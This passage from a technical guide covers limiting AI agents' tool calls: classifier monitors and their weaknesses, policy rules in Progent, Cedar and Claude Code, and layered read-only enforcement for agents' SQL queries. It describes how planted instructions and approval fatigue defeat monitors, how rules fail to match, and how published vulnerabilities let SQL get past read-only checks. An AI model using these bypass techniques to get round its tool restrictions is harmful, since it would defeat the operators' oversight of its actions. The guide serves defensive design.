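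A classifier can also be manipulated through the text it reads. Anthropic therefore gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's own explanations. This prevents instructions planted in a web page, or the agent's arguments that an action is safe, from reaching the classifier directly. But the classifier then can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a search result or made it up.

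Users who approve tool calls also make mistakes. Trident's monitor asked for approval about once per attacked run, and 6% to 9% of its requests showed the attacker's call. No attack succeeded if the user rejected all of those requests, but if the user approved everything, 3% to 5% of attacks succeeded in the main tests, and the strongest attack designed against Trident succeeded 10% of the time. Real users will fall somewhere between, and the 93% acceptance rate in Claude Code suggests that many won't read every request carefully.

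### Combining the two

These weaknesses are a good reason to use judgement only where a rule can't decide. In the version of auto mode that Anthropic tested, fixed rules allowed read-only tools and edits inside the project folder, and most actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode also suspended any broad permissions the user had set, such as running every shell command, because they would have let the most dangerous actions skip review. Rules that forbid an action still apply in every mode. If the classifier's server returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

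Auto mode also has a simple guard with memory. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user to step in. This limits how many times an agent can vary a refused call to get it through.

ToolFence divides the work in a similar way. It checks ordinary calls against rules and uses a separate model only when the agent needs a permission that the original plan left out. Once the model approves that kind of call, the rules can handle later ones. On a subset of its tests, tasks took 1.63 times as long as without the defence, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL, an earlier system that runs the agent's plan in a special interpreter. AWS's AgentCore, a platform for running agents, offers guardrail conditions alongside fixed rules.

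The shop could check a refund in the same sequence. Trusted code binds the customer, and a rule confirms that the order belongs to that customer and that the amount is at most 200 dollars. The guard then checks the daily total and reserves the money. Only refunds that pass these checks go to a model that reads the conversation. If the model refuses the refund, the guard releases the reservation. This way, the model doesn't review calls that a rule would refuse.

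Larger refunds can go to an employee for approval, but the shop should still set a maximum that no approval can override. Trident has such a limit, called the root policy. The administrator writes it in advance, and even calls the user has approved must satisfy it. If the shop's maximum is 1,000 dollars, a tired employee might still approve a refund the shop doesn't owe, but couldn't approve one for 9,000 dollars.

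## Writing the rule and choosing where it is checked

The shop's 200-dollar refund cap needs only an argument rule, but so far it is an English sentence. Someone has to rewrite it in a form a program can apply, then decide which program will apply it. Mistakes at either step are easy to miss, because a rule that never matches a call causes no errors.

### The parts of a rule

Progent's rule language is small and has the parts that most such languages share. Shi and colleagues define a policy as a list of rules, each with four parts:

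- an effect, which is `allow` or `forbid`;
- the name of one tool;
- conditions on that tool's arguments, all of which must hold for the rule to apply;
- a fallback, which is what happens in place of a blocked call.

A condition can compare an argument with a fixed value, look for it in a list, or match it against a regular expression (a pattern for text). It can also pick out one item of a list or test the list's length. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message.

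In this notation, the shop's cap could look like this, with the second rule's fallback left out:

```
forbid process_refund when { 200 < amount },
  fallback return "Pass refunds over 200 dollars to staff."

allow process_refund when { 1 <= amount and amount <= 200 }
```

When the agent proposes a call, Progent takes these steps:

1. It selects the rules for the tool that the call names.
2. It puts the forbid rules ahead of the allow rules.
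3. It goes through them in that order, filling in the values from the call, and stops at the first rule whose conditions hold. If that rule is a forbid rule, Progent blocks the call and uses the rule's fallback. If it is an allow rule, the call runs unchanged.
4. If no rule's conditions hold, Progent blocks the call and uses a default fallback.

Suppose the agent proposes refunds of 199, 9,000 and −40 dollars. For 199 dollars, only the allow rule applies, so the refund goes through. For 9,000 dollars, the forbid rule applies at once, and the agent receives the message about staff. For −40 dollars, neither rule applies, so Progent blocks the call by default.

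The one-dollar minimum prevents negative amounts. A payment system might treat a negative refund as a charge to the customer. A negative refund would also reduce the running total counted against the shop's daily cap, which would allow more refunds that day.

The forbid rule is there for its message, since the allow rule alone would already block a 9,000-dollar refund. In the published procedure, a rule's own fallback takes effect only when a forbid rule applies, and every other refusal gets the default. Progent's default message gives the agent a reason and a request to try other tools or arguments. That is poor advice for a refund cap, because an agent trying to refund 350 dollars might split it into refunds of 200 and 150.

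### The same cap in Cedar

AWS's AgentCore applies rules written in Cedar at a gateway, a server that stands between agents and their tools. AWS released this feature for general use in March 2026, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) stresses that security staff can change the rules without touching the agent's code. The refund cap needs a single policy:

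```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount >= 1 &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

The principal is the logged-in caller, the action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway, for which a real policy would give a longer identifier. The tool's arguments are under `context.input`. Cedar reaches decisions much as Progent does. As AWS explains, it allows a call only if the call matches at least one `permit` policy and no `forbid` policy. The three refunds therefore get the same decisions as before. Because a matching `forbid` overrides any `permit`, the shop can also switch off refunds in an emergency by adding one `forbid` policy.

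A limit is easy to leave out, as AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* shows. Its refund tool takes a whole number of dollars, and its policy has the condition `amount < 1000`. The reader tests the policy with a refund of $500, which the gateway correctly allows, and one of $2,000, which it correctly denies. Neither test reveals that a refund of −$500 also meets the condition. Whether a negative refund does any harm depends on the code that pays it.

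Since August 2026, AgentCore has also supported Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls. Any valid Cedar policy is also valid in Dogwood. Unlike Cedar, Dogwood can limit a running total, but simultaneous calls can still exceed the limit if the policy is written carelessly. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three simultaneous 2,000-dollar transfers under a 5,000-dollar cap. The policy stops the third transfer if it adds up requests, but not if it adds up completed transfers. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, conditions on earlier calls cover only the current session, so Dogwood may be a poor fit for the shop's daily cap.

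### Details that stop a rule from working

Claude Code has unusually detailed documentation on how its argument rules match calls. An operator can write a rule as `Tool(param:value)`. For example, `Agent(model:opus)` applies when Claude Code starts a helper agent and requests the Opus model. The rule either blocks the call or makes Claude Code ask the user first, depending on where the operator puts it. Anthropic lists several cases in which such a rule will not match, most of which can arise in any rule language.

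One is an omitted argument. Claude Code never matches a parameter that the model leaves out, so even `Agent(model:*)`, where the asterisk stands for any value, has no effect on a call that relies on the default model. The shop has the same problem if `export_customers` treats a missing `filter` as every customer. In Cedar, the author can test whether an optional argument is present, as AWS's *Common policy patterns* shows, and the shop could permit an export only when:

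```
context.input has filter && context.input.filter != ""
```

The second half matters because an empty filter is present but may still match everyone.

Another gap is that Claude Code's parameter rules can match only the top-level fields of a call, not nested ones. If the shop's `change` argument were a map of settings, no such rule could block changes to the fraud checks while allowing changes to the banner colour. Progent's conditions can check values inside an argument, but it is often simpler to give a dangerous setting its own argument or its own tool.

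Numbers need care because a tool's schema and the policy language may have different types. AgentCore turns a schema's `integer` into Cedar's `Long` type and its `number` into `Decimal`, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. Cedar's documentation gives these types different comparisons. If the shop changed `amount` from `integer` to `number` so that the agent could refund $39.50, the upper limit in its policy would have to become:

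```
context.input.amount.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("200.00"))
```

Cedar's validation catches a comparison that doesn't suit the type, so this mistake should show up before the policy is in use. But it can't catch a wrong unit. If the tool expects cents, `amount <= 200` passes validation but caps refunds at two dollars.

A value can also have several names. Claude Code compares a rule with the exact text the model sends, before converting that text to a standard form, so the rule `Agent(model:opus)` matches the short name `opus` but not the full model ID. Suppose the shop refuses changes when `environment` is "production", but the tool also accepts "prod" and "Production". The agent could then change the live system by sending one of those names instead. The shop could convert the value to a standard form before checking it, as Claude Code does with web addresses, where capital letters and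 a final dot make no difference. Allowing only "staging" is safer, because it also blocks names the rule's author didn't think of.

Finally, a program might not load a rule. When Claude Code reads a settings file, it skips any rule that restricts the arguments of an MCP tool. It lists the skipped rule in a dialog when an interactive session starts, and in the output of a diagnostic command. The operator has to pass the rule as a command-line option instead. An operator who never looks at those messages could run the shop's agent for months without the limit, so the rule is worth testing with one call it should refuse.

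### Why Claude Code won't allow a call by one argument

Claude Code accepts parameter rules for refusing a call or asking the user, but not for allowing one. Anthropic's reason is that one acceptable value doesn't show that the whole call is safe. If the shop allowed every call in which `environment` is "staging", it would also allow whatever the model put in `change`. The shop can refuse production changes without checking `change`, because one bad value is enough to make a call dangerous.

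Each of these rules can name only one parameter, which is another reason not to use them to allow calls. Two refusal rules on different parameters block any call that matches either one. Two allow rules would similarly allow a call that met only one condition, when the operator probably wanted to require both. An operator who needs to allow calls based on their arguments can use a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before the call and that can approve or block it.

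Progent and Cedar accept allow rules that restrict only one argument, such as the shop's refund cap. The cap leaves `order_id` open, so something else has to confirm that the order belongs to the customer. A rule like this can also become looser without anyone editing it. If a developer adds an optional `pay_to` argument to the refund tool, the old rule permits any value for it. The operator should therefore review the allow rules whenever a tool's schema changes, and make sure that each argument either has a condition or is open on purpose.

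Rules are also hard to move between products. In Claude Code, a rule that requires the user's approval takes priority over one that allows the call. In Microsoft's agent for running cloud systems, according to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, the rule that allows the call takes priority, so that users can skip approval for tools they have already checked. A call that matches both rules would therefore need approval in Claude Code but run at once in Microsoft's agent.

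### Comparing two versions of a policy

A policy with dozens of rules is hard to review by eye, and a small edit can loosen it by accident. Progent checks for this with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For a given tool, let *v* be the list of argument values in a call. The policy *P* allows the call if the following formula is true:

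*Φ*<sub>P</sub>(*v*) = (no forbid rule in *P* applies to *v*) and (at least one allow rule in *P* applies to *v*).

A new policy *P′* is a narrowing of *P* if, for every tool,

for all *v*, *Φ*<sub>P′</sub>(*v*) ⇒ *Φ*<sub>P</sub>(*v*).

This fails only if some *v* makes *Φ*<sub>P′</sub> true and *Φ*<sub>P</sub> false, so the solver can look for such a call. If the shop lowers its cap from 200 to 150 dollars, the call would need an amount that is at most 150 and above 200. No such amount exists, so the change is a narrowing. If the shop raises the cap to 250 dollars, a refund of 201 dollars shows that the change is an expansion. The solver works on the inequalities directly, so it doesn't have to try every amount.

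AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a retailer's agent that may apply a bulk discount to an order of at least 50 items, unless the order contains limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition, so that the exception covers only orders that contain limited-edition products and have more than 200 items. This change narrows the exception and so widens the permission, though most reviewers would probably think the added condition made the policy stricter.

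Write *q* for the number of items and *L* for "the order contains limited-edition products". The two versions are:

- old: *q* ≥ 50 and not *L*;
- new: *q* ≥ 50 and not (*L* and *q* > 200).

When *L* is true and *q* is between 50 and 200, the new version allows a call that the old one refused. In AWS's example, an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar's analysis tool reports that the new version is more permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds, which the edit didn't change.

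The tool can also find faults within one set of policies. In one AWS example, a refund policy can never allow anything because its author wrote "and" instead of "or", which requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. Another policy allows a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which is always true. In a third example, one policy allows gold customers refunds under $100, but another forbids them any refund under $500, so the first policy has no effect. By default, AgentCore rejects a new policy if the analysis finds such a problem.

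The analysis can't check whether a policy does what its author intended. The tutorial's `amount < 1000` has no lower limit, but the analysis doesn't flag this because the condition is neither contradictory nor always true. InfoQ reports that a policy set can no longer be analysed this way if it includes Dogwood's conditions on earlier calls. The shop could avoid that by using only plain Cedar at the gateway and keeping its daily total in the refund tool's own server, where the total would also carry over from one chat to the next.

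### When one policy sits above another

An operator often wants general limits on everything the agent does and tighter ones for the current task. Progent checks each call against a general policy first. If a rule in that policy allows or forbids the call, that decision is final. If no rule matches, Progent checks the call against a task-specific policy, which a language model usually writes.

Under Progent's procedure, a task policy can allow calls that the general policy alone would not, although Shi and colleagues claim that it cannot. Suppose the shop's general policy contains only one rule, which forbids refunds over 1,000 dollars. On its own, this policy allows nothing, because Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. But if there is also a task policy and the agent proposes a 40-dollar refund, no general rule matches, so Progent checks the task policy. If the task policy allows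 the refund, it runs.

If *F(G)* is the set of calls that the general policy explicitly forbids, the procedure actually gives

*A(G, T)* = *A(G)* ∪ (*A(T)* \ *F(G)*).

The agent may make any call that the general policy allows, plus any call that the task policy allows and the general policy doesn't forbid. *A(G)* is therefore a subset of *A(G, T)*, not the reverse. The last column of the table below shows what the result would be if both policies had to allow a call.

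| General policy | Task policy | Progent | If both must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the call | Allows it | Blocked | Blocked |
| Allows the call | Refuses it | Runs | Blocked |
| Has no matching rule | Allows it | Runs | Blocked |
| Has no matching rule | Refuses it | Blocked | Blocked |

Progent's experiments depended on the third row. In the AgentDojo tests, the general policy allowed read-only tools and forbade nothing. If the claimed inclusion had been true, the agent could never have sent a payment or an email, though many of AgentDojo's tasks involve banking and managing mail. The flaw doesn't affect the measured results, but an operator who relied on the claim could be badly surprised.

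There is still a weaker guarantee that no task policy can override an explicit prohibition. The shop should therefore write its outer limits as forbid rules, such as one against any refund over 1,000 dollars, instead of just leaving those actions out of the general policy's allow rules. It should also use general allow rules sparingly. As the second row shows, once the general policy allows refunds up to 200 dollars, a task policy for answering delivery questions can't remove that permission.

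Other products combine policies in a similar way, but their descriptions of the result are more careful. In Microsoft's system, rules for a single agent or conversation can only add permissions and can never weaken a global refusal. In Claude Code, a refusal at any level of the settings overrides permission at any other. AWS is stricter when a caller from another account wants to use an agent, because the policies on the agent's runtime and on its endpoint must both explicitly allow the request. This requirement does give the inclusion that Progent claims, since neither policy can permit what the other refuses.

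### Where the check can run

The same cap on refunds could run in several places between the model and the payment system, and each has access to different information.

| Enforcement point | What it can take into account | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schema shown to the model | Which tools and values the operator wants the model to use | The call itself |
| Agent program | Every tool the program has, and the conversation | Calls made by other programs |
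| Gateway | The caller, the tool and the arguments, for all connected agents | Built-in tools, traffic by other routes and the shop's records |
| Tool's server | The arguments and the shop's current records, for every caller | The user's task and calls to other tools |
| Credential or resource | The operation that reaches the database or account | The reason for it, and sometimes which agent is responsible |

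The schema can keep a tool or a value out of the model's view. In Claude Code, a rule that refuses a whole tool removes it from the model's context. If a rule refuses only some of a tool's calls, the tool stays visible and Claude Code blocks those calls when the model attempts them. AgentCore leaves a tool off the list it sends to the agent if its policies would refuse the tool whatever the arguments. The shop's refund tool would stay on the list, because some refunds are allowed. GitHub recommends hiding tools in its command-line agent so that the model doesn't attempt calls that will fail.

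Hiding a tool from a model is a good way to reduce failed calls, but a later check still has to refuse any calls the model makes to it. AWS argues that a model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists. That is mostly right, but a model could guess a common name such as `send_email` or read it in a planted message.

The agent program is the best place to catch calls to its built-in tools. Progent can run there in what Shi and colleagues call library mode, which takes a few lines of code and covers those tools. Its proxy mode needs no change to the agent. The user points the agent at Progent's server instead of at the model and the MCP servers. In this mode, Progent can't protect built-in tools that don't use MCP. These may include the agent's own shell, which could be its most dangerous tool.

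An agent program's configuration can weaken the checks inside it. Claude Code enforces its permission rules in its own code, so the model can't get past them by arguing. But a user can install a mod, an add-on that can answer permission checks. If the session has neither settings managed by the organization nor a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a rule would block. An organization that wants a limit users can't override needs to manage the settings centrally or put the check outside the user's machine.

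A gateway checks calls from many agents against one set of rules, provided their traffic goes through it. The July 2026 version of MCP made this easier. Clients must now put the tool's name in a header, a labelled line before the body of a web request. Model Context Protocol specifies that servers can also mark particular arguments for clients to copy into headers. Previously, a gateway had to decrypt the request and search its body to apply a rule to an argument, and the Agentic AI Foundation found that in most cases nobody wrote such rules.

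However, a check that relies on a header can fail if the header and body don't match. If a client put "staging" in the header and "production" in the body, a gateway that looked only at the header would approve a change to the live system. According to Zuplo, a company that makes gateways, the specification requires a server that reads the body to reject a request if the tool names don't match. A gateway that checks an argument only by its header needs the server to reject mismatches in that argument too.

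### A central check or a check at the resource

AWS argues for a central check in its account of why it chose Cedar. The model can't be relied on to enforce its own limits, because a planted instruction or a mistake can override its prompt. Checks in the code of the agent or its tools are more reliable, but they are hard to review when they are scattered across many services. A gateway puts the rules in one place, where an auditor can read them and software can analyse them without studying the agent. AWS sells such a gateway, but its argument is sound for limits that apply to many tools or agents. If the shop ran six agents, it would be much better off maintaining one refund cap than six copies.

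The argument is weaker for rules that depend on facts about the world. One of AWS's example policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it takes that date from the tool call. AWS points out that the model supplies a call's arguments, whereas the customer's tier comes from a signed login token that the model can't change. So if the model passes yesterday's date for an order from last year, the gateway applies the rule correctly to that date and permits the refund, because it has no way to look up the order. The discount example has the same weakness, because the model could leave "limited edition" out of the list of product types.

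The refund tool's server can look up the order's date, owner and price in the shop's records, so the model only has to supply the order number. The server also checks requests that never went through the gateway, such as those from a developer's test script. A limit set further along, on the database or the payment account, applies to anyone who uses the same credential, whichever tool they call. If the agent's database account can't write to the customer table, a harmful write through that account fails whether it comes from `run_query`, a new tool that nobody has written rules for, or a shell command.

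Limits at the resource are usually coarser, though. A payment provider might let the shop set a maximum refund for an access key, but it can't tell whether the customer asked for the money. If several agents share one key, the maximum has to be high enough for the agent that issues the largest refunds. Each resource also has its own way of setting limits, so the rules end up scattered, as AWS warns.

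The shop can reasonably use several of these places, putting each check where the information it needs is available. The gateway can enforce the refund range, the list of fields for exports and the ban on production changes, since these checks need only the arguments and the caller's identity. The refund server can confirm that the order belongs to the customer, that the refund is no more than the customer paid and that the daily total is within its limit. The credentials can rule out operations that no support task needs.

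When a call has to pass all of these checks, a mistake in one place doesn't remove the limits in the others. If someone accidentally raises the gateway's cap to 10,000 dollars, the refund server will still reject a 9,000-dollar refund on a 90-dollar order.

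## Allowing database queries that only read

The shop may want to keep `run_query` for questions its narrower tools can't answer, such as which orders contained a recalled battery. The agent only needs to read data for this, so the obvious rule is to accept only SELECT, SQL's command for retrieving data. Several makers of MCP servers have tried to enforce that rule by checking the query's text, but security researchers have repeatedly found ways around the checks.

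### Why a SELECT can change data

One string can hold several SQL statements separated by semicolons. If the software that passes the string to the database accepts more than one statement, the string can start with a harmless SELECT and then delete data.

A single SELECT can also call functions, which are routines stored in the database. Most only calculate something, such as an average, but some can update a table, end another user's connection or read a file on the database's machine. Suppose the shop has a function, `close_order`, that marks an order as complete and returns its number. A SELECT that calls `close_order` changes the order, but the query's text doesn't show this because the function's code is in the database.

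### Checking the first word

The simplest check is whether the query starts with "select". ExecuteAutomation's server for connecting agents to PostgreSQL and other databases used this check. It ignored leading spaces and capitalization, compared the first six letters with "select" and passed the query on without checking the rest. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025) describes the flaw, which is also listed as CVE-2025-59333.

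This restriction stops an agent that openly tries to insert or delete a row. It doesn't catch extra statements added to a query, which this server's database software accepted, or function calls within a permitted query. In the published demonstration, a permitted SELECT cut off a five-minute query running on another connection. The advisory lists no corrected version. It recommends rejecting strings that contain more than one statement, limiting the tables each user can query, and giving the server a database account with narrow permissions.

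A first-word check can also fail because of an argument other than the query. Akamai, a cloud and security company, found that a server for the analytics database Apache Doris put the value of `db_name` in front of the query and then checked only the first part of the combined string. SQL placed in `db_name` could therefore run. Any check on the text has to cover the final string, after the server has combined the pieces.

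As a quick patch for Anthropic's old server for SQLite, another database, the security company Trend Micro suggests refusing any query that contains a semicolon. This blocks extra statements, but it also blocks harmless searches for text containing a semicolon, and it doesn't restrict which functions a query can call.

### Refusing dangerous keywords

A more thorough check searches the whole query for forbidden words. AWS's server for PostgreSQL does this unless the operator turns writing on. According to AWS Labs' *Amazon Aurora Postgres MCP Server*, it refuses commands that change data or the current session's settings, as well as some functions known to be dangerous, such as the one that ends other connections.

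In September 2026, AWS published two bulletins about gaps in this list. The first, *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), warns that crafted SQL could change data despite the read-only mode. An attacker could put the SQL into material that a legitimate user then passed to the server. A separate article on the patch, also titled *CVE-2026-85787*, explains what the list had missed. The list blocked the command that changes session settings but not a function with a longer name that does the same thing. Putting a function's name in quotation marks could also hide it from the check. Version 1.1.7 added the missing function and several others to the list, and it removes such quotation marks before looking for forbidden words.

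The second bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), describes a more serious gap. The server's check let through a form of a data-copying command that can start programs on the database's machine. The attack worked only if the operator ran PostgreSQL on their own machine and had given the server's account either full administrative rights or special permission to start programs. Version 1.1.7 fixed this too, but the attack would have failed even on the old version if the account had only ordinary read permissions.

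Other AWS servers had similar faults. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reports that comments inside a query could hide a statement from the read-only check in the server for MySQL databases. DocumentDB takes a query as a series of processing steps, and the check in its server missed two kinds of step that write their results back to the database, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026).

New versions would not solve the problem, because nobody can list every dangerous construct in advance, and database updates and extensions add more. AWS Labs therefore describes the keyword list in its documentation as a "best effort" measure and tells operators not to rely on it alone. Keyword lists can also block legitimate queries. If the shop's list blocked any query containing the word "drop", the agent couldn't search for a drop-leaf table.

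### Parsing the query

A parser works out the grammatical structure of the SQL, so the check can confirm that the string contains exactly one statement, that the statement is a SELECT, and that every table and function in it is on an allow list. This is much better than matching words because the parser distinguishes a command from quoted text, so the drop-leaf table causes no trouble, and the check refuses unfamiliar functions by default.

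But the check must cover every place in the structure where a function can appear. Postgres MCP Pro, another server for PostgreSQL, had a "restricted mode" with an allow list of functions. The check didn't apply to functions in the FROM clause, the part of a query that usually names tables, according to VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function*. This could let an attacker read files on the database's machine. VulnCheck rates the flaw's severity at 9.2 out of 10. The news site Forkast advised operators to watch for a corrected release and meanwhile to use a database account that can't read the machine's files.

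Parsing a query also doesn't reveal what a permitted function or view does. If someone adds `close_order` to the allow list, mistakenly believing that it only looks up an order, the check will approve it every time. Views, which are stored queries that can be used like tables, raise the same problem because a permitted view may read from tables that aren't on the list.

### Opening a read-only transaction

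The remaining two steps rely on the database itself. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as one unit, and PostgreSQL can open one in read-only mode. PostgreSQL then refuses commands that insert, update or delete rows in ordinary tables, and commands that create, alter or remove tables or change permissions, according to its *SET TRANSACTION* documentation. The restriction also covers commands inside functions, so `close_order` would fail.

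Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL, published as an example for other developers, relied on this mode. For each call, the server:

1. took a database connection from a shared pool;
2. opened a read-only transaction;
3. ran the string from the agent;
4. rolled back the transaction and returned the connection to the pool.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that step 3 accepted several statements in one request. The first could end the transaction, and the others would then run with all the privileges of the server's database account. In Datadog's test, one such request deleted every table.

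The corrected server sends the query as a prepared statement, a form in which PostgreSQL accepts only one statement at a time. It also closes the connection after each call instead of returning it to the pool, because session settings last as long as the connection. Datadog showed that an attacker could set a time limit of one millisecond, so that almost any later query on that connection failed, including other users' queries. Using an account without write privileges doesn't prevent this, since PostgreSQL lets ordinary users change that setting for their own session.

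A researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the first release, and Datadog reported it independently in April 2025. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, released a corrected copy that month. Anthropic corrected the source code in May and archived the project, but the published package still contained the flaw in August, when it had about 21,000 downloads a week.

Read-only mode has limits even if nothing can end the transaction early. PostgreSQL's documentation calls it a "high-level notion of read-only" that doesn't prevent all writes to disk. For example, it permits changes to temporary tables. It also doesn't stop a function from ending someone else's connection or reading a file, so it would not have closed the gap in Postgres MCP Pro.

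### A database role without write privileges

In PostgreSQL, a role is an account with its own privileges. If the server logs in with a role that can't delete rows, a deletion fails however the query is worded, even if the query escapes a read-only transaction. AWS recommends such a role in both of its September bulletins on the PostgreSQL server. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, builds one into its MCP server.

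| | AWS's recommended role | Supabase's read-only mode |
|---|---|---|
| Setting it up | The operator creates the role in SQL | The operator adds `read_only=true` to the server's address |
| Running a query | The role may connect, use named schemas (groups of tables) and select from their tables; its transactions are read-only by default | The server runs SQL as a read-only PostgreSQL user |
| Other tools | The operator must limit them separately | The server disables tools that make changes |

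The last row is easy to overlook. Supabase's server has tools that can pause a project or deploy code, and a read-only database user would not restrict them. AWS's PostgreSQL server can create database clusters using an AWS credential instead of the database role, so limiting only the role does not prevent this.

AWS's sample role can select from every table in the schema, including any that developers add later. The shop should name the tables one by one, or the role could read a new table of staff salaries as soon as someone created it. The sample's last line sets `default_transaction_read_only`, which a session can switch off, so it doesn't force transactions to be read-only as the sample says. The operator can instead depend on the role's lack of write privileges to prevent changes to the data.

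A role's permissions don't restrict what a function does if the function runs with its owner's privileges. PostgreSQL lets developers mark functions to run this way, and by default any role may call a new function. If the shop's developers had marked `close_order` this way, a role that can only select could still use it to close orders. The operator should withdraw permission to call such functions. A read-only transaction provides a second barrier if someone forgets to do so.

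The table below compares the five checks on six queries. Each check is used on its own, and the server's account has full privileges for the first four. The parser and the role allow access only to the tables for orders, order items and deliveries.

| Query | First word | Keyword list | Parser with allow lists | Read-only transaction | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a delivery date | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
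| Search for a "drop-leaf table" | Runs | Blocked by mistake | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Select an order, then delete it | Runs | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked, unless the string first ends the transaction | Blocked |
| Call `close_order` | Runs | Runs | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked, unless the function has its owner's privileges |
| Read staff salaries | Runs | Runs | Blocked | Runs | Blocked |
| Compare every order with every other order for an hour | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

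None of the five stops the last query, which changes nothing but could slow down the whole shop. It needs a time limit.

### What a check on the text adds above a role

*MCP Servers for SQL* (Vivek, 2026) relies first on a read-only database role and second on a parser. Vivek, whose company Draxlr sells database dashboards, reasons that if a faulty parser lets a write query through, the database will still reject it. That order seems right, and the parser is still useful.

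A text check can reject a query before it reaches the database and return a message explaining why. The software blogger kakakakakku (2026) used Claude Code to attempt an insertion through AWS's PostgreSQL server. The server blocked it and returned the message, "Your MCP tool only allows readonly query." An agent that receives this can stop trying to write, whereas a bare permission error might lead it to look for another account. But the message also included advice to change the server's configuration to allow writing. This advice helps a developer but is risky to give a coding agent, which may be able to edit the configuration file. The shop's message could instead list the tables the agent may read and tell it to pass requests for changes to staff.

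Vivek recommends an alert whenever the server refuses a query because it contains a forbidden keyword or several statements. A support agent has little reason to produce such queries, so a sudden run of them may mean that someone is attacking it.

Some servers go further and provide separate tools for reading and writing. AWS's server for Aurora DSQL, another of its databases, offers `readonly_query` and `transact`, and `transact` works only if the operator has enabled writes. The operator can then let the agent read freely but require approval for writes. This protects the database only as well as the reading tool's limits are enforced. Google Cloud's `execute_sql_readonly` runs with the privileges of the logged-in database user, so it makes sense to limit that user's privileges too.

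### Fixed queries with typed arguments

All of these measures try to contain SQL that the model has written. The fixed queries behind the shop's narrow tools avoid the problem. For example, `get_delivery(order_id)` could use this one:

```sql
SELECT status, delivery_date
FROM sales.deliveries
WHERE order_id = $1 AND customer_id = $2;
```

The model provides the order number for `$1`, and trusted code fills in `$2` from the customer's login. The server sends the statement and the two values to the database separately. PostgreSQL parses the statement before it fills in the values, so a value can't add a command. If `order_id` is an integer, the database rejects anything else. If it is text, the database treats any SQL in the value as part of the order number and finds no match.

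The software developer Willison (2025) cites this method, called parameterisation, as a security measure that fully protects against one kind of attack. Developers can still forget to use it somewhere, but correcting that mistake restores full protection. A keyword list never gives full protection, because developers can't know what they have left out of it.

The guarantee covers only the statement's structure. Without the condition on `customer_id`, the query would return the delivery for any valid order number, even if the order belonged to another customer.

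Datadog Security Labs calls constrained, parameterised queries the obvious solution for conventional applications, but says agents often need more open-ended tools. The shop can use both, with fixed queries for the questions customers ask every day and `run_query` for the rest.

### Setting up `run_query` for the support agent

Suppose the recalled batteries came from batch K-204. To find the affected orders, the agent needs to read the tables for orders and order items. The shop also wants it to answer unusual questions about deliveries, so the role gets three tables:

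```sql
CREATE ROLE support_reader WITH LOGIN PASSWORD 'change-me'
  NOSUPERUSER NOCREATEDB NOCREATEROLE NOREPLICATION;

GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO support_reader;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA sales TO support_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON sales.orders, sales.order_items, sales.deliveries
  TO support_reader;

ALTER ROLE support_reader SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
ALTER ROLE support_reader SET statement_timeout = '5s';
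```

The role has no access to the customer table or to staff records, but it can read every column of the three tables open to it. Even permitted reads can disclose private data, so they need their own limits.

When the agent calls `run_query`, the tool's server takes these steps:

1. It parses the query and confirms that it is a single SELECT that uses only the three tables and a short list of functions, such as those for counting and adding. If not, it returns a message that explains the limit.
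2. It opens a new connection as `support_reader` and starts a read-only transaction with a five-second time limit.
3. It sends the query as a prepared statement.
4. It reads at most 101 rows of the result and gives the agent the first 100. If there was another row, it adds that the result is incomplete.
5. It rolls back the transaction and closes the connection.

The recall query passes all of these checks. If the agent tries to cancel an affected order in the same string, step 1 rejects the string. If a parser bug lets the string through, the prepared statement still accepts only one command, and the database role doesn't have permission to change orders.

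A five-second time limit should be enough for a support question. Google Cloud's tool allows 30 seconds by default, as does one of the PostgreSQL servers listed on Socket, a site that analyses software packages. A session can change the role's time limit, just as it can change read-only mode, which is another reason to allow only one statement per call and to open a new connection for each call.

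Vivek suggests limiting rows by adding a LIMIT clause to any query that lacks one, but a query could then include its own limit of a million rows. Counting the rows as they arrive and stopping at the limit prevents this. A query can also return a lot of data in one row, for example by joining every delivery address into a single piece of text. The shop can leave the functions that do this off its allow list and cap the size of the result, as Google Cloud does at 10 megabytes. The shop has to tell the agent when either cap leaves out rows, or the agent may tell a manager that 100 orders contained the battery when the true number is 340.

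The role also gives access to every customer's orders. That suits an agent helping staff with a recall, but an agent answering a customer should see only that customer's orders. PostgreSQL can filter rows by customer with a feature called row-level security. Vivek recommends that the server take the customer's ID from the login and store it in a setting that lasts for one transaction, and that the database return only the rows that match it. However, a query written by a model might call the function that changes settings and put in another customer's ID, so the allow list in step 1 would always have to exclude that function. It is safer to offer `run_query` only in staff sessions and use the fixed queries in customers' chats.

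## Limiting which data fields leave and who receives them

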